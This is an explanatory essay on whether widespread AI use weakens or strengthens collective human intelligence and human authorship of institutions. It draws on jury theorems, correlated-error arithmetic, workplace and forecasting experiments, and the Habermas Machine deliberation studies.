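# Whether Widespread AI Erodes or Extends Collective Human Intelligence and Human Authorship of Institutions

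## What do collective intelligence and human authorship mean here?

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems, make judgements or create knowledge, often better than its members could alone. Juries, markets, parliaments, scientific fields and online encyclopedias draw on it. Human authorship means that people form the judgements behind an institution's decisions, can give the reasons for those decisions, and can change them. The spread of artificial intelligence (AI) bears on both because people now use it to look things up, write and make decisions. ChatGPT and its sister products had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

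Some researchers fear that people who consult the same few AI systems will make the same mistakes, learn less for themselves and leave more decisions to machines. Others expect AI to make groups smarter, because a person with a capable assistant can read more, check more and join discussions that used to require expertise. Part of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. A society can get better at solving problems while its members decide less of what it does, so each question needs its own evidence.

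### The ox at Plymouth

The standard example of collective intelligence comes from a livestock show. Visitors to the West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards afterwards, discarded thirteen as defective or illegible, and ranked the other 787. In *Vox Populi* (1907), he reported that the middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198.

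Both numbers were slightly off. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to the worksheets and found that the ox had weighed 1,197 pounds and that the middle guess (the median) was 1,208. The mean of all the guesses, which Galton published later in answer to a reader's letter, was 1,197 pounds, exactly the ox's weight. Individual guesses were much less accurate, with a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, and only one person guessed the exact weight.

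A perfect score was partly luck, because if 787 people make independent errors of that size, with no general tendency to guess high or low, their average will typically miss by about 2 pounds. That is still very good, and the contest met most of the conditions a crowd needs to get that close.

Galton thought the average competitor in the ox-weighing contest was about as well equipped to judge the ox as the average voter is to judge most political issues. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied that the great majority were probably butchers, farmers or other men who worked with cattle and estimated meat for a living. If he was right, the contest is weaker evidence for the wisdom of the general public than its fame suggests.

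They also differed from one another and judged separately. A butcher and a farmer may look at different things in an animal, so they tend to make different errors, and errors in opposite directions cancel. Galton noted that the judgements were "uninfluenced by oratory and the like". A confident auctioneer shouting a figure beforehand could have pushed hundreds of guesses in the same direction.

The last condition is a good method of aggregation. Aggregation means combining many people's information or judgements into one result. Here the median and the mean differed by 11 pounds. Galton preferred the median on democratic grounds, because a majority of the voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low. The mean happened to be closer to the true weight. One contest cannot show that the mean is more accurate in general, but Galton's preference shows that people may choose a method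 for its fairness as well as its accuracy.

### Condorcet's theorem and the shared adviser

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, considered a group voting by majority on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. He assumed that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and that the votes are independent, so knowing whether one voter was right doesn't help predict whether another was. Under those assumptions, adding voters makes a correct majority more likely (for odd-sized groups, which avoid ties), and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. Each vote is like the toss of a coin weighted slightly towards the correct answer. A few tosses can easily come out wrong, but the majority of many tosses will probably be right.

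If voters are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote among three of them is right about 65% of the time. With 17 voters, the majority is right 80% of the time, and with 101, about 98%.

Now suppose all 101 voters consult the same adviser, who is right 80% of the time, and vote as the adviser recommends. Each voter's accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but the majority's falls from roughly 98% to 80%, because the majority is now right only when the adviser is. The same adviser would raise the accuracy of a committee of three from 65% to 80%, and would help any group of fewer than seventeen. Whether shared advice helps depends heavily on how many independent judgements it replaces.

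This can happen even when some voters use their own judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a classical model, which it traces to work by Boland, Proschan and Tong in 1989, in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability and otherwise votes independently. Suppose that the leader is right 80% of the time, voters are right 60% of the time on their own, and each voter has an even chance of copying. When the leader is wrong, a voter can be right only by voting independently and judging correctly, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. The majority therefore repeats nearly all of the leader's mistakes, and its accuracy is again about 80%. With these accuracies, a large enough crowd can outvote a mistaken leader if each voter's chance of copying is below one in six. Above that rate, adding voters makes the majority more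 likely to repeat the leader's mistake.

Even with a secret ballot, voters who don't influence one another can make the same mistakes because they are affected by common causes, such as the same evidence, the same concepts and methods, or even the same noise or heat in the room. A widely used AI system is another such cause. If two people who have never met privately ask the same model the same question, they may no longer be independent voters in Condorcet's sense.

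Dietrich and Spiekermann have proved a more realistic theorem that allows votes to have common causes. They assume that votes are independent once those causes are fixed, and that circumstances push voters towards the truth by any given margin at least as often as they push them away from it by that margin. A majority is then more likely to be right in a larger group, but only up to a limit. That limit is the chance that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the chance that they favour neither side. If the shared evidence misleads people on one question in ten and helps on the rest, no electorate, however large, will be right more than 90% of the time.

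This is a strong argument for worrying about shared sources, but the same theory also contains the best reason to welcome them. People who deliberate pool their evidence, which makes their views less independent but usually better, because each person judges from more evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes members of such a group as internalising its diversity. An AI system that shows each user the strongest unfamiliar argument could have the same effect. Agreement is harmful only when it reflects correlated error, the tendency of people to be wrong in the same direction, because a vote or an average cannot correct a mistake that nearly everyone has made.

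### How much correlated error costs

For estimates such as the weight of an ox or next year's inflation, the cost has an exact formula. Let n people make unbiased estimates, meaning that no one has a standing tendency to err high or low. Each person's error has variance s² (the square of its standard deviation, s), and the errors of any two people have correlation r. The variance of the group's average is then

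s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

The variance of the summed errors is n variances of s² plus n(n − 1) covariances of rs². An average divides the sum by n, which divides its variance by n² and gives the expression above. As the group grows, the term containing n shrinks, but s²r stays the same.

Suppose that one hundred people estimate the same quantity, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10. The error of their average estimate has a standard deviation of 10/√100, or 1. Then they all start using an AI system that halves the standard deviation of each person's error to 5 but makes the errors correlate at 0.5. The variance of the average becomes 25 × (0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 12.6, so its standard deviation is about 3.6. The group's error has more than tripled even though each person's error has halved. In a group of three, the same change reduces the group's error from 5.8 to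 4.1.

| People in the group | Group error without AI (s = 10, r = 0) | Group error with AI (s = 5, r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| 7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.5 |

These figures are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. Even a small correlation between people's errors can make a large group much less accurate. For one hundred people, a correlation of just 0.03 cancels the benefit of halving everyone's error. At a correlation of 0.5, the hundred are about as accurate as two people whose errors are independent.

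The calculation also favors AI in one respect, because it assumes unbiased estimates. If a system is consistently biased in one direction and its users adopt that bias, the group's average will carry the full bias, however large the group is.

If the entrants' errors in the ox contest had been just as large but correlated at 0.1, the average would typically have missed by about 20 pounds instead of 2. Nobody could have seen the problem from the cards alone, because an error that everyone shares shifts all the guesses together without spreading them out, and can leave a crowd looking reassuringly unanimous. Exposing it would require comparing the guesses with the ox's true weight, or with guesses from people who drew on other sources.

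How large r is in practice depends on how many people rely on AI, how heavily, and whether they put similar questions to similar systems. Use is broad but still shallow in many workplaces. In August 2026, Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults that summer and found that 45% of workers used AI for work at least monthly. The reported benefits were concentrated, with 9% of workers accounting for more than half of the hours respondents said they had saved.

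Which tasks people hand to AI matters more for r than how often they use it. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they now spend less time searching and writing, while most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort. People gather evidence for their judgements by searching, so a common cause of error could easily enter there. But these findings are self-reported, and none of the three surveys measured whether AI users make the same mistakes. Experiments on writing have directly measured homogenization, a fall in the variety of ideas, texts or methods across a population, but this is not quite the same as correlated error, because people can write similar essays and still disagree about how to vote.

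### Three tests of authorship

Everything so far concerns whether a group gets the right answer. Jury theorems cover only that question. In them, a decision is right if it meets an external standard of correctness, regardless of whether anyone had a right to take part in it. Human authorship needs separate tests of who formed the judgement, who can give the reasons for it, and who could have decided otherwise.

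When an official refuses a building permit, she forms the judgement herself if she reads the application, weighs the objections and concludes that the building would block a fire route. If she signs a refusal because an AI system recommended it, she has not formed the judgement, though her name is on the letter. Real cases will often fall between these two, as when she reads an AI system's summary of the file and makes up her own mind from that.

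The official can give the reasons for the refusal only if she can explain why they support it, answer an applicant who disputes them, and recognise a fact that would change the result. A written justification is not enough, because a language model can produce a fluent one for almost any decision. She could have decided otherwise only if she had the authority, the time and enough understanding to reject the recommendation. An official who must decide on two hundred recommendations in a morning has the formal authority to reject them but not the time to assess each one.

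The second test was already harder for groups than for individuals long before AI. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes damages, which he does only if there was a valid contract and he broke its terms. The first judge thinks both are true. The second accepts the contract but sees no breach. The third thinks he broke the terms but that the contract was void. If they vote on the outcome, the builder wins two to one. If they vote on each question separately, a majority finds a valid contract and a majority finds a breach, which together make him liable. Philosophers call these the conclusion-based and premise-based procedures. Each judge's reasons are coherent, but under the conclusion-based procedure the court reaches a verdict that contradicts its majority findings. Courts have to work out a justification they can defend, because adding up votes does not supply one. A ministry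 faces the same problem if it asks an AI system to reduce ten thousand consultation replies to one recommendation. The result might be a fair summary and still rest on a line of reasoning that none of the respondents holds.

Human authorship cannot require each decision-maker to do everything alone, because people have never run their institutions that way. Ministers sign papers they have barely read, judges rely on their clerks, and city councillors don't check the engineer's sums themselves. In those cases, however, some person formed the judgement and knows the reasons for it, and others can question, overrule or replace that person. Now that some officials draft with AI, a chain can form in which every person relies on the next and none of them made the judgement. The tests apply to the institution as a whole, which can meet them to a greater or lesser degree.

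### When performance and authorship part ways

A city health department could buy an AI system that ranks restaurant kitchens by which to inspect first. Inspectors working down the list might find far more violations than before, and fewer people might fall ill. But if nobody in the department can say why one kitchen ranks above another, and the rules forbid inspectors to change the order, then human authorship has fallen even though performance has risen.

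A year later the council, tired of complaints from restaurant owners, gives the choice back to the inspectors. They set the order at open meetings, explain it to anyone who asks and revise it when an owner makes a good case. This increases human authorship, but performance falls because the inspectors miss dirty kitchens that the system would have caught.

The city does not have to trade one for the other. The inspectors could use the system to look for patterns, check those patterns against their own visits, and write the ones that hold up into public rules that they understand and can amend. They might then catch more violations and still make the decisions themselves. Or the city could do worse on both, if the experienced inspectors leave and nobody remains who would notice that the system's data are out of date. These cases are invented, but they show why the city cannot learn what has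 happened to authorship from a trial that measures only violations found.

That loss may matter even if fewer people fall ill, partly because many public decisions have no agreed standard of correctness. An AI system can estimate the number of food poisoning cases, but even an accurate estimate doesn't settle how much inconvenience to restaurants is worth one avoided case, and whoever decides that is making policy.

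A second answer comes from the older argument over whether the most competent citizens should rule. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people judge political questions better than others, but he rejects rule by the competent because nobody can establish who they are beyond reasonable doubt, and those excluded from the decision could rightly object to being ruled on that basis. AI may reduce this doubt on narrow factual questions, because a forecasting system's record can be scored in a way that a statesman's wisdom cannot. Defenders of human authorship would then need the stronger claim that people are entitled to an equal chance to influence the decisions that govern them, even when another person or an AI system has proved to be the better judge.

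## Do groups that use AI decide and agree better than groups that do not?

Many people stay out of discussions that affect them because they struggle to write in the language the others use or can't keep up with the reading. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can translate, draft and summarise for them. In *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence*, Burton, Lopez-Lopez, Hechtlinger and colleagues (2024) described this as one of several ways AI could extend what groups can do.

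The 28 authors also expect models to speed up the search for ideas, bring useful information into a debate, and find common ground between people with different opinions, according to the Max Planck Society's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models*. The potential gain is largest for very big groups. Carnegie Mellon University's *New Paper Articulates How Large Language Models Are Changing Collective Intelligence Forever* gives the example of an online forum in which a model combines thousands of contributions into one plan. If that worked, the group could use knowledge that would otherwise be lost because nobody had time to read every contribution.

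Burton and colleagues also warn of several risks. Models learn from text available online, so they can miss minority views and overstate common ones. Users may then believe most people accept a norm when most don't, an error known as pluralistic ignorance. A model can also pass false claims on to everyone who consults it. And people who get answers from a chatbot have less reason to contribute to Wikipedia or to Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Burton and colleagues want developers to disclose the sources of their training data and accept outside audits.

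The article recommends closer study of how these effects balance out. Experiments that compare people with and without an AI system provide some of the most direct evidence.

### Product teams with and without AI

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, ran such a comparison at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Their analysis covers 791 employees who each spent a day in an online workshop between May and July 2024. They worked on real problems from their own business units, such as baby care or grooming, and proposed new products, packaging or ways of selling.

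The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Each pair combined a research and development specialist with a commercial one, as the company's own early-stage teams do. Expert evaluators scored the proposals' quality from 1 to 10 without knowing which came from AI users. The table shows how much higher each arrangement's average score was than that of people working alone without AI, using figures from the published version of *The Cybernetic Teammate*.

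| Arrangement | Proposals | Quality (standard deviations above one person without AI) |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 154 | 0 |
| Two people, no AI | 115 | 0.24 |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. A gain of 0.37 standard deviations would move an average proposal to roughly the 64th percentile of those written by people working alone without AI.

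The result for pairs is less clear. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. The data fit anything from a small loss to a gain of about 0.4. Adding a second person to someone who already had AI raised the score by only 0.02 and doubled the labour.

This may be partly because AI supplied what the colleague would have brought. Without AI, research staff leaned towards technical ideas and commercial staff towards marketing ones, while AI users from both departments wrote more balanced proposals. AI mostly improved the ideas people came up with. It helped them much less in choosing among those ideas, the part of the job closest to making a decision.

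The experiment had no condition in which GPT-4 worked alone, so we cannot tell how much the people added to the AI-assisted proposals. It also lasted only one day, and experts judged the proposals before any customer had seen them. Most of the research is narrower still. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) found that over 70% of the experiments it reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks. It also suggests that larger teams, and teams whose members are more able and get on better, gain more from AI.

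### When a combination loses to its better half

To test what people add to AI, a study must compare people and AI working together with AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Across 370 results, the two together performed an average of 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone.

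This is a harder test than the one at Procter & Gamble. If people score 50 alone, AI scores 80 alone and the two together score 75, the combination does much better than people alone but worse than AI alone. A company deciding whether to keep a human reviewer needs the comparison with AI alone.

Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, describes an experiment on fake reviews in which AI alone was right 73% of the time and human involvement lowered its accuracy. This could happen even if a person checking the AI's verdicts were twice as likely to overrule a mistake as a correct answer. Suppose she checks 1,000 verdicts, of which 730 are right and 270 wrong, and overrules a tenth of the right ones and a fifth of the wrong ones. She would then introduce 73 errors and correct 54, so accuracy would fall to 71.1%.

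In general, let a be the system's accuracy, f the share of its correct answers that the person spoils, and c the share of its mistakes that she corrects. The accuracy of the combination is

a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c,

which exceeds a only if c/f is greater than a/(1 − a). When the system is right 73% of the time, she has to be 2.7 times as likely to overrule a mistake as a correct answer. At 95% accuracy she has to be 19 times as likely. Better machines therefore make useful human supervision harder, unless the person knows something the system doesn't or can tell when it is out of its depth.

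MIT Sloan, where the three researchers work, reports that combinations of people and AI did best in tasks where people alone outperformed AI and in tasks that involved creating content. The second finding fits the product workshop, where AI users wrote proposals. The meta-analysis covers studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, ending seven months after ChatGPT appeared, so its average is weak evidence of how today's models compare with people, but a combination will still do worse than AI alone if people overrule the AI wrongly more often than rightly.

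### People, bots and markets as forecasters

Forecasting is a good way to compare people with current AI because forecasts can be checked against what later happens. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuously updated test in which AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events. The human benchmark comes from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction.

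Superforecasters were still ahead of language models in October 2025. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

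By July 2026, superforecasters had lost their lead over AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on questions that the institute generates from databases, such as economic and financial series. One system also ranked above them on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which more often concern novel, one-off events.

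In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters' results date from a single round in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on market questions, so an entrant can do well by copying it. As of 11 August 2026, neither the superforecasters nor any of the 527 forecasters tested had clearly beaten that price, after allowing for the number of comparisons.

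Live contests avoid the problem of an old human benchmark. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly sets a team of ten professionals against a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a latest gap of 0.26 points, statistically indistinguishable from a tie, though people still took the top four individual places. However, de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was leading a separate Metaculus tournament in August 2026 and that AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

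In the summer contest, a team of the ten best bots nearly tied the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed them by about 12 points. The weaker bots may simply have been poor forecasters, or they may have made the same errors as one another. The team scores alone don't show which.

Combining human and AI judgments can work better than having one check the other. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system that searches the news, reconciles several forecasts of the same event and adjusts the result statistically. The system was less accurate than the consensus of liquid prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the market consensus was more accurate than using the markets alone.

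A weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one in this way if their errors differ enough. Suppose both are unbiased, and the standard deviation of the errors is 10 for the market and 12 for the AI system. Giving the AI forecast some weight helps if the correlation between the two sets of errors is below 10/12, or about 0.83. At a correlation of 0.5, the best blend gives the AI forecast roughly a third of the weight and cuts the standard deviation of the error from 10 to 9.3. With a fixed blend, nobody has to decide case by case which forecast to believe, which is where the reviewer of the 1,000 verdicts went wrong.

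How much ordinary language models add to a market is disputed. Vaticinus Research, in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), analysed 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that leading models added almost nothing beyond the price. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, though that figure comes from only one round. These results could be consistent with Alur and colleagues' finding, since they tested a purpose-built system on different questions. Good Judgment argues for superforecasters working with AI, but contests between people and bots can't test that combination.

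Decisions also depend on forecasts of what would happen under each option. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but lists these conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. City officials choosing whether to build a tram line, for example, need to know how it would change traffic. An AI's good record on questions like whether the line will open by June is only indirect evidence that it can predict this.

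### How the Habermas Machine works

AI could help with disputes over values, which better forecasts won't settle, by finding a position that people with different views are willing to accept.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built the Habermas Machine at Google DeepMind to help people find common ground (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

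A group of five people might be asked whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. Without talking to the others, each person spends five minutes writing a short paragraph that gives an opinion and usually some reasons for it. The AI system works like a mediator who meets each side separately and then returns with a proposal.

One language model takes the five paragraphs and generates a set of candidate group statements, for example 32. A second model, the personalised reward model, uses what each participant wrote to predict how that participant would rank the candidates. The system then runs a simulated election with these predicted rankings, giving each participant's ranking equal weight.

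A language model asked for many statements will produce some that are nearly identical, which can split the vote. Suppose three of the five people favour one compromise and two favour another. If the model writes three versions of the more popular compromise and everyone votes only for a single favourite, each version might get one vote and lose to the rival with two. The designers therefore chose a ranked-choice rule under which similar statements don't split the vote.

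The participants then rate and rank a set of these statements themselves, and their rankings determine the winner. Each person privately writes a critique of the winning statement, for example that it ignores how easily parents could influence a 16-year-old's vote. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to produce revised statements by the same method. The group votes again, and each person then chooses between the winning first draft and the winning revision. The process takes about fifteen minutes per question.

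### What changed in the groups

To compare the Machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators were trained and could earn a generous bonus for statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the Machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. Because the mediators were amateurs, we can't infer from this result how the Machine would compare with a professional.

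A separate panel of readers found the AI statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

In a further experiment with 50 groups, everyone wrote critiques, but only some of the revised statements took them into account. Participants preferred those statements, so the effort they had put in does not fully explain their preference for revisions.

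The researchers also asked people for their own position on each issue before and after the session. They measured agreement by subtracting the minority's percentage from the majority's, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. After mediation, this score rose by an average of about eight points. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority raises it by 40, so the average change equals about one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share of discussions with unanimous agreement rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

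When 75 more groups read and rated one another's opinions with no mediator, agreement did not change. But when human mediators wrote the statement that a group preferred, opinions converged about as much as they did with the Machine. The separate-rooms method may therefore explain more of the convergence than the AI does. The AI clearly adds speed, since it wrote in seconds what took a person several minutes.

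On average, the statements reflected minority opinions at least in proportion to the minority's size. Where a group disagreed, the minority made up 29% of it on average. In an analysis of the texts, minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

Finally, the team recruited 200 people who matched the British population on age, ethnicity, region and other characteristics, and held three weekly sessions of a virtual citizens' assembly in 2023. Support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

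### Better judgement or better wording?

Wording explains some of the Machine's success. Its statements were about a fifth longer than the human mediators', and participants tended to rate longer statements higher, although they still endorsed the Machine's more strongly once the researchers controlled for length. Participants reported no change in their view after 60% of discussions, and after 67% they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own opening paragraph did. They must have given both answers in at least a quarter of cases, apparently because the statement put what they already thought into better words.

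That is useful, but it isn't a change of judgement. The shift in people's own positions is stronger evidence that judgements changed too, because participants rated their positions separately from voting on the text. The experiments could not show whether the new judgements were better, because they asked about contested public policies and had no correct answers to score against. The virtual assembly also left out the expert testimony and fact-finding of an ordinary citizens' assembly, and the Machine does not check facts. Five people who share a false belief about the asylum system could unanimously endorse a clear statement of it.

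One alternative is to compare AI's influence with that of a process people already respect. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses an issue in small groups and answers the same questions before and after. *DeliberationBench* (2026) used past polls as a benchmark for Americans' one-to-one conversations with chatbots on 65 policy proposals. The chatbots tended to move opinions in the same direction as the polls had, but partisan polarization fell only in the polls. Talking to a chatbot may teach people some of what they would learn in a deliberation without bringing them closer to their opponents.

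AI can also help people prepare for a discussion they then hold themselves. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), participants reflected on an issue with an AI guide before deliberating with others. During the deliberation, the gap between a group's most extreme opinions shrank by 0.56 on average, compared with 0.45 and 0.37 in two other conditions. The researchers do not count a change of opinion as good or bad in itself, since it could come from weighing the other side's arguments or from unwanted steering by the AI. They were somewhat reassured that opinions moved in the same overall direction in all three conditions. In *Beyond argumentation*, a study of 5,000 people, an AI system that prompted participants to spell out their supporting arguments moderated extreme positions on one form of gun regulation. These designs leave more of the reasoning to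 the participants than a system that writes the group's statement for them.

Critics of the Habermas Machine doubt that agreement is the right target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several of them, including Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with the kind of deliberation Habermas had in mind. The paper concludes that endorsement alone is a poor measure of quality, and that participants must be able to trace, contest and change how a system represents them. The Machine does reasonably well by that standard in a group of five. A participant who dislikes a sentence can say so and see whether the revision addresses her complaint, though she can't see why the system showed her those particular statements.

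### Who chooses the question and the model?

The participants decided which statement won, but the researchers had already chosen the questions. They had a language model expand a small set of example questions, then vetted the results to avoid provoking offensive comments, which left about 5,500. For the citizens' assembly, they chose nine questions on topics that earlier participants had rated as highly important.

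Choosing the question is ordinary practice in an experiment, but it would be a form of power in government. A council that asks residents how to cut the library budget has already decided to cut it. Even a perfect summary of their answers will not show that they would rather raise parking charges, unless some of them say so instead of answering the question.

*Towards Automating Deliberation?*, by Palomo Hernández, examines the idea of democracy built into the Habermas Machine through its designers' choices about what to optimise, which data to train it on and how to combine people's rankings. A different voting rule could give minorities more weight. If the reward model misreads people who write in a dialect, their views would count for less, possibly without their ever knowing.

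Participants may also trust such a system for the wrong reasons. They knew that an algorithm had written the statements. In a letter summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that people may have seen the AI as objective because they misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved towards positions that the Machine's statements had favoured, and found no significant relationship. That makes a large political bias less likely, though a test on one small assembly could easily miss a modest one.

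The designers address many of these points in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). They define "common ground" as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which need not be their deepest beliefs. A statement can therefore record where a group agrees and where it disagrees, and serve as the agenda for its next meeting. They see the output as a proposal for people to revise, approve or reject, and say it should not produce binding policy on its own. To protect participants from being misread, they suggest showing them the system's predictions about their preferences and letting them correct the errors.

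This is a good answer to the charge that the Machine forces a consensus, but it does less to settle who should control it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* leaves open who should train and run such a system. The designers also don't know whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes are real. A participant who knows how the system works might exaggerate her opinion to pull the statement her way.

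Finding common ground is harder in larger groups. The experiments used groups of about five, and the designers warn that a statement meant to please a thousand people could be short and bland. It would also be hard to check, because few people will read a thousand opinions to see whether the summary includes one that nobody expressed. The designers propose splitting a thousand residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level.

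Splitting people into groups can also distort the outcome. If simple majorities decided at each level, 216 of the 1,000 residents could win, with six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters (6 × 6 × 6). The distortion should be milder with the Machine, which writes compromises instead of counting majorities, but results from groups of five can't show how much of a minority's view would survive three rounds of compromise.

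### From mediators to representatives

No independent team appears to have repeated the Habermas Machine experiments, and no public body appears to have used the Machine for an official decision. Governments have adopted simpler tools. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) presents a study with the OECD of 50 uses of AI in citizen participation across 22 countries. Chatbots, automatic translation, and tools that sort and summarise comments were among the most common. During the Conference on the Future of Europe, a translation tool let citizens submit ideas in any of the European Union's 24 official languages, according to The Good Lobby's *How is AI enabling citizen participation in government*.

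This kind of translation is close to what Burton and colleagues hoped for, because it includes people whom language would otherwise exclude. Summaries are riskier, because a government may see only what the software keeps. *Democracy's Compression Problem*, from Reboot Democracy, argues that officials should be able to trace a summary back to what people wrote, and that the people it represents should be able to challenge it. A ministry could meet both conditions by publishing the comments behind each finding and inviting corrections before it decides.

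*Habermolt* (2026) proposes going beyond AI mediation and letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It points out that AI mediators save work for the mediator but not for the participants, who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Representatives could include many people who would never give up an evening for a public meeting, and an accurate one might serve a person better than having no say. But people often find out what they think when they see a draft they dislike. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants wrote objections after reading the group's first statement, and those objections improved the second. A representative would have to guess such objections in advance, and someone who had not followed the discussion would find it hard to notice a wrong guess.

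## Does AI narrow the range of ideas people produce?

AI raised the quality of proposals at Procter & Gamble, but a company looking for one outstanding product also needs its teams to propose different ideas. If fifty teams all suggest a refillable razor, the company has one idea to test instead of fifty. Making ideas more alike could therefore leave a group worse off even when AI improves each member's work.

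AI can narrow the range of ideas people produce when many people consult a few models, the models favour probable answers, and people keep much of what the models offer. A language model builds its answer from words that are likely to follow the previous ones, so common ideas come up more often than rare ones. Two people who separately ask for the same kind of help may therefore get similar ideas.

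Suppose parents planning a child's party choose evenly among twenty themes on their own. Two of them will pick the same theme 5% of the time. An AI model suggests space half the time and five of the other themes 10% of the time each. Two parents who each follow its suggestion will match 30% of the time (0.5² + 5 × 0.1²). If each parent follows the suggestion half the time and otherwise chooses alone, they will match about 11% of the time.

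These numbers are invented, but they show why ideas that AI writes can be much more alike than ideas that people write with its help. Studies of AI-written ideas are cheaper and more common, but their results don't apply directly to people writing with AI.

### How researchers measure variety

Most studies use a specialised language model to turn each text into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers. Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. For example, the product ideas of an adjustable book holder and a laptop riser would have similar vectors, while a strap for carrying a water bottle would be far from both. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity, and it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A common measure of a set's diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity over every pair of texts.

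The scores have no fixed meaning, because they depend on the model that computes the vectors. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that random pairs of Reddit comments had an average similarity of 0.92 under one model and 0.11 under another. The scores also depend on text length. Under the first model, the same 20,000 long comments had an average similarity of 0.904 when cut to their first 10 words and 0.968 at 150 words.

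Comparisons are more reliable within one experiment, where everyone answers the same question at similar length and the researchers use the same vectors. Even then, a high similarity score could reflect shared style instead of shared ideas, so the better studies check for style separately.

### Better stories that resemble one another

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind, in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some writers had no AI, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and others could ask for up to five. Of those with access, 88% asked for at least one idea.

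Six hundred other people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had used AI. Access to five AI ideas raised ratings for novelty by 8% and for usefulness, which covered qualities such as suitability for the audience and potential to become a book, by 9%. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most, while high scorers gained little.

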